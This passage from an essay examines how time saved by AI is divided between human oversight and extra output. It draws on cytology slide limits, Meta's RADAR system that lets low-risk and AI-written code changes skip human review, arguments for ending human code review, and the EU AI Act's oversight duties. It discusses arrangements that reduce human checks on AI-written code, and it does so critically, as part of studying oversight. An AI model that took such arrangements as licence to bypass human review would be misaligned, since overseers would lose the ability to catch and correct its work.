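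The fall in abnormal findings may be somewhat smaller than reported. The three people's separate counts give a rate of 8.6% in the last period, while the group total implies 9.7%. The fastest reader also accounted for most of the fall. But Elsheikh reports a similar result from a second laboratory, where three other cytotechnologists used a different machine. Abnormal findings there fell from 15.5% to 10.5% as the workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day.

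Abnormal findings in the first experiment fell even though the average workload stayed just within the legal limit. Under rules that the FDA clarified in 2010, a slide counts as half if someone checks only the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if they then examine the whole slide. By that count, the daily workload rose from about 66 slides to 83. In the last period the cytotechnologists screened for an average of 6.7 hours a day, which gives a proportional limit of about 84 slides. Two of the three slightly exceeded their own limits, calculated the same way. The task force recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day.

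These experiments show that reading speed matters, but they don't measure the effect of the legal limit. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who served on the task force, told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons quality had improved since 1988. That is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and laboratories introduced other checks in the same period. She also said that the original numbers had no scientific basis.

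A laboratory that limits how much each person reviews has to spend more on wages or report results more slowly, because it can't report a result until someone has examined the slide. Either is difficult, since *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes staff shortages, rising volumes and short deadlines in American laboratories. A software company with a similar limit could merge the extra changes unread, so it would also need a rule that nothing is released without review.

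Limits on the number of items reviewed also go out of date as tools improve. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, a newer digital system cut average review time from 138 seconds a slide to 70, while agreement with the final diagnosis stayed similar. If the permitted number of slides stays the same, cytotechnologists can keep the saved time or spend it on difficult slides, but if regulators raise the limit in proportion, the extra slides will take up that time.

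### Less review per item

Asking people to check their own work before submitting it puts some of the time AI saves them into oversight, without anyone having to change jobs. One engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks everyone to run the team's AI review agent before submitting a change, then asks AI the same question again to see whether they did.

The drawbacks are that authors spend longer on each change and their checks aren't independent. An author who misunderstood the problem may approve a well-written change that solves the wrong problem. Newman and colleagues still recommend the step, but warn that it may not be enough to free reviewers for larger questions, because authors and reviewers look at a change differently.

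AI review can also create more to read. In the survey, 53% of respondents said AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% said they were difficult or slow to verify at least that often. This may be one reason people who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up.

Another approach is to let low-risk code changes through without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system for doing this. Changes per developer at the company had risen by 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

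RADAR first excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause a failure. By default, a change written by a person can skip human review only if it is among the safest 5%. The limit rises to 50% for AI-written changes that come from an approved set of instructions with a good record over the previous 60 days. An AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as safe, with at least eight out of ten confidence, and automated tests must pass. A person reviews any change that doesn't meet all of these conditions.

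RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers later undid the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often. These figures are weak evidence on whether skipping human review is safe, because RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

Adams and colleagues give an example that shows how much sorting alone can do. Their risk model might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause failures. The other 90% of changes would then cause only 40% of the failures, so the flagged changes would be

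(60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5

times as likely to cause one, even if reviewers never caught anything. A fair test would randomly send some of the changes that RADAR accepts to human reviewers and compare the results, much as the Swedish screening trial did with mammograms.

Experts at Meta examined the failures and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is some evidence that human review would have added little, but that is easier to say afterwards than to show, and the experts worked for the company that built the system.

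The savings are also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring it to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. They also report a more plausible 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. They didn't measure whether reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier changes, so it isn't known whether RADAR protects oversight or just reduces it.

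Few companies could copy the system easily, because it needs a record of past failures to estimate risk from, good automated tests, and a way to switch off any source of changes that starts causing problems.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain code to colleagues more cheaply than people can. He considers having people review everything AI writes the worst option, because they can't keep up and so approve changes that look correct, which delays work without providing real scrutiny.

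The company StrongDM has adopted this position. It tells AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to Newman and colleagues.

Monperrus offers no new data and acknowledges a weakness in the argument. If the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same mistakes both times. Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree, which would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

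Still, in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check blocked far more of them than people did, which supports part of the argument. But the experiment tested quick approvals of single commands, and a reviewer who spends half an hour on a change may do much better.

The Debian operating system project and OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice, take the opposite position. Newman and colleagues report that both have guidelines requiring human review of every pull request, for security and because a person should be responsible for the code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects, which found that 118 had AI policies and that 74% of those required human involvement.

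Better AI could address the concern about security but not the one about responsibility. If a person must answer for a change, that person is still needed however accurate an AI reviewer is. But when an overloaded reviewer approves a change without reading it, the review gives others someone to blame and doesn't protect against flaws. Requiring human review without providing time for it could therefore produce the rubber-stamping that Monperrus describes.

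Ending human review would also remove one way people learn the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had built an AI review agent but hesitated to let it run alone, because reviewing was the main way to keep track of the product. A company without human review would need another way to keep people familiar with its software.

The two sides disagree less than you would think from their slogans. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code that a named person is legally accountable for. Much of the disagreement is about how many changes fall into these groups and whether software can reliably identify them.

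### Does the law guarantee time for oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

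Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or limits how many decisions one person may oversee. A court or regulator might decide that "support" includes enough time, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at 1.2 seconds per case, the average in Cigna's claim reviews. But overseers have no numerical limit to cite, unlike cytotechnologists. The Act comes closest to setting one for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This adds reviewers but doesn't guarantee that each has enough time.

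The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the EU amended the law in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. This is a 16-month delay for the listed areas, but the duties on human oversight haven't changed, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

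Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay has mostly given the EU more time. Raposo objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so someone who wants stronger protection for overseers would criticise the delay for a different reason.

The delay leaves time to make the standards more specific. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, so a standard that specified how to calculate a safe workload could have real influence. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Even a good standard wouldn't cover most code review, because most software isn't a high-risk AI system.

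### Can an agreement protect the time?

Employers and staff can also agree in advance what will happen to saved time. Trials of shorter working weeks suggest that such agreements can last. Between 2015 and 2019, public employers in Iceland shortened the week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for more than 2,500 workers without cutting their pay, and trade unions later negotiated shorter hours for many others. In Britain, 61 companies tried shorter hours in 2022, most with a four-day week, and 56 said they would continue.

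The British companies volunteered, and those that expected problems presumably stayed out, so the results may not apply to a typical employer. Workers in both countries took the saved time as leisure, so the trials show that an agreement can keep some of it from going to extra work, but not that people would spend it on careful review.

Review hours would be harder to protect than a day off. Everyone can see whether the office is empty on a Friday, but someone with a code change open on the screen may be answering messages or directing an AI agent. An agreement that covers only hours can also fail when the workload grows. Guaranteeing each of the five reviewers in the first worked example eight hours a week wouldn't have stopped the time per pull request from falling when the number of pull requests tripled. Their agreement would also have to cap merges at 80 pull requests a week, or give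 reviewers more hours when more pull requests arrive.
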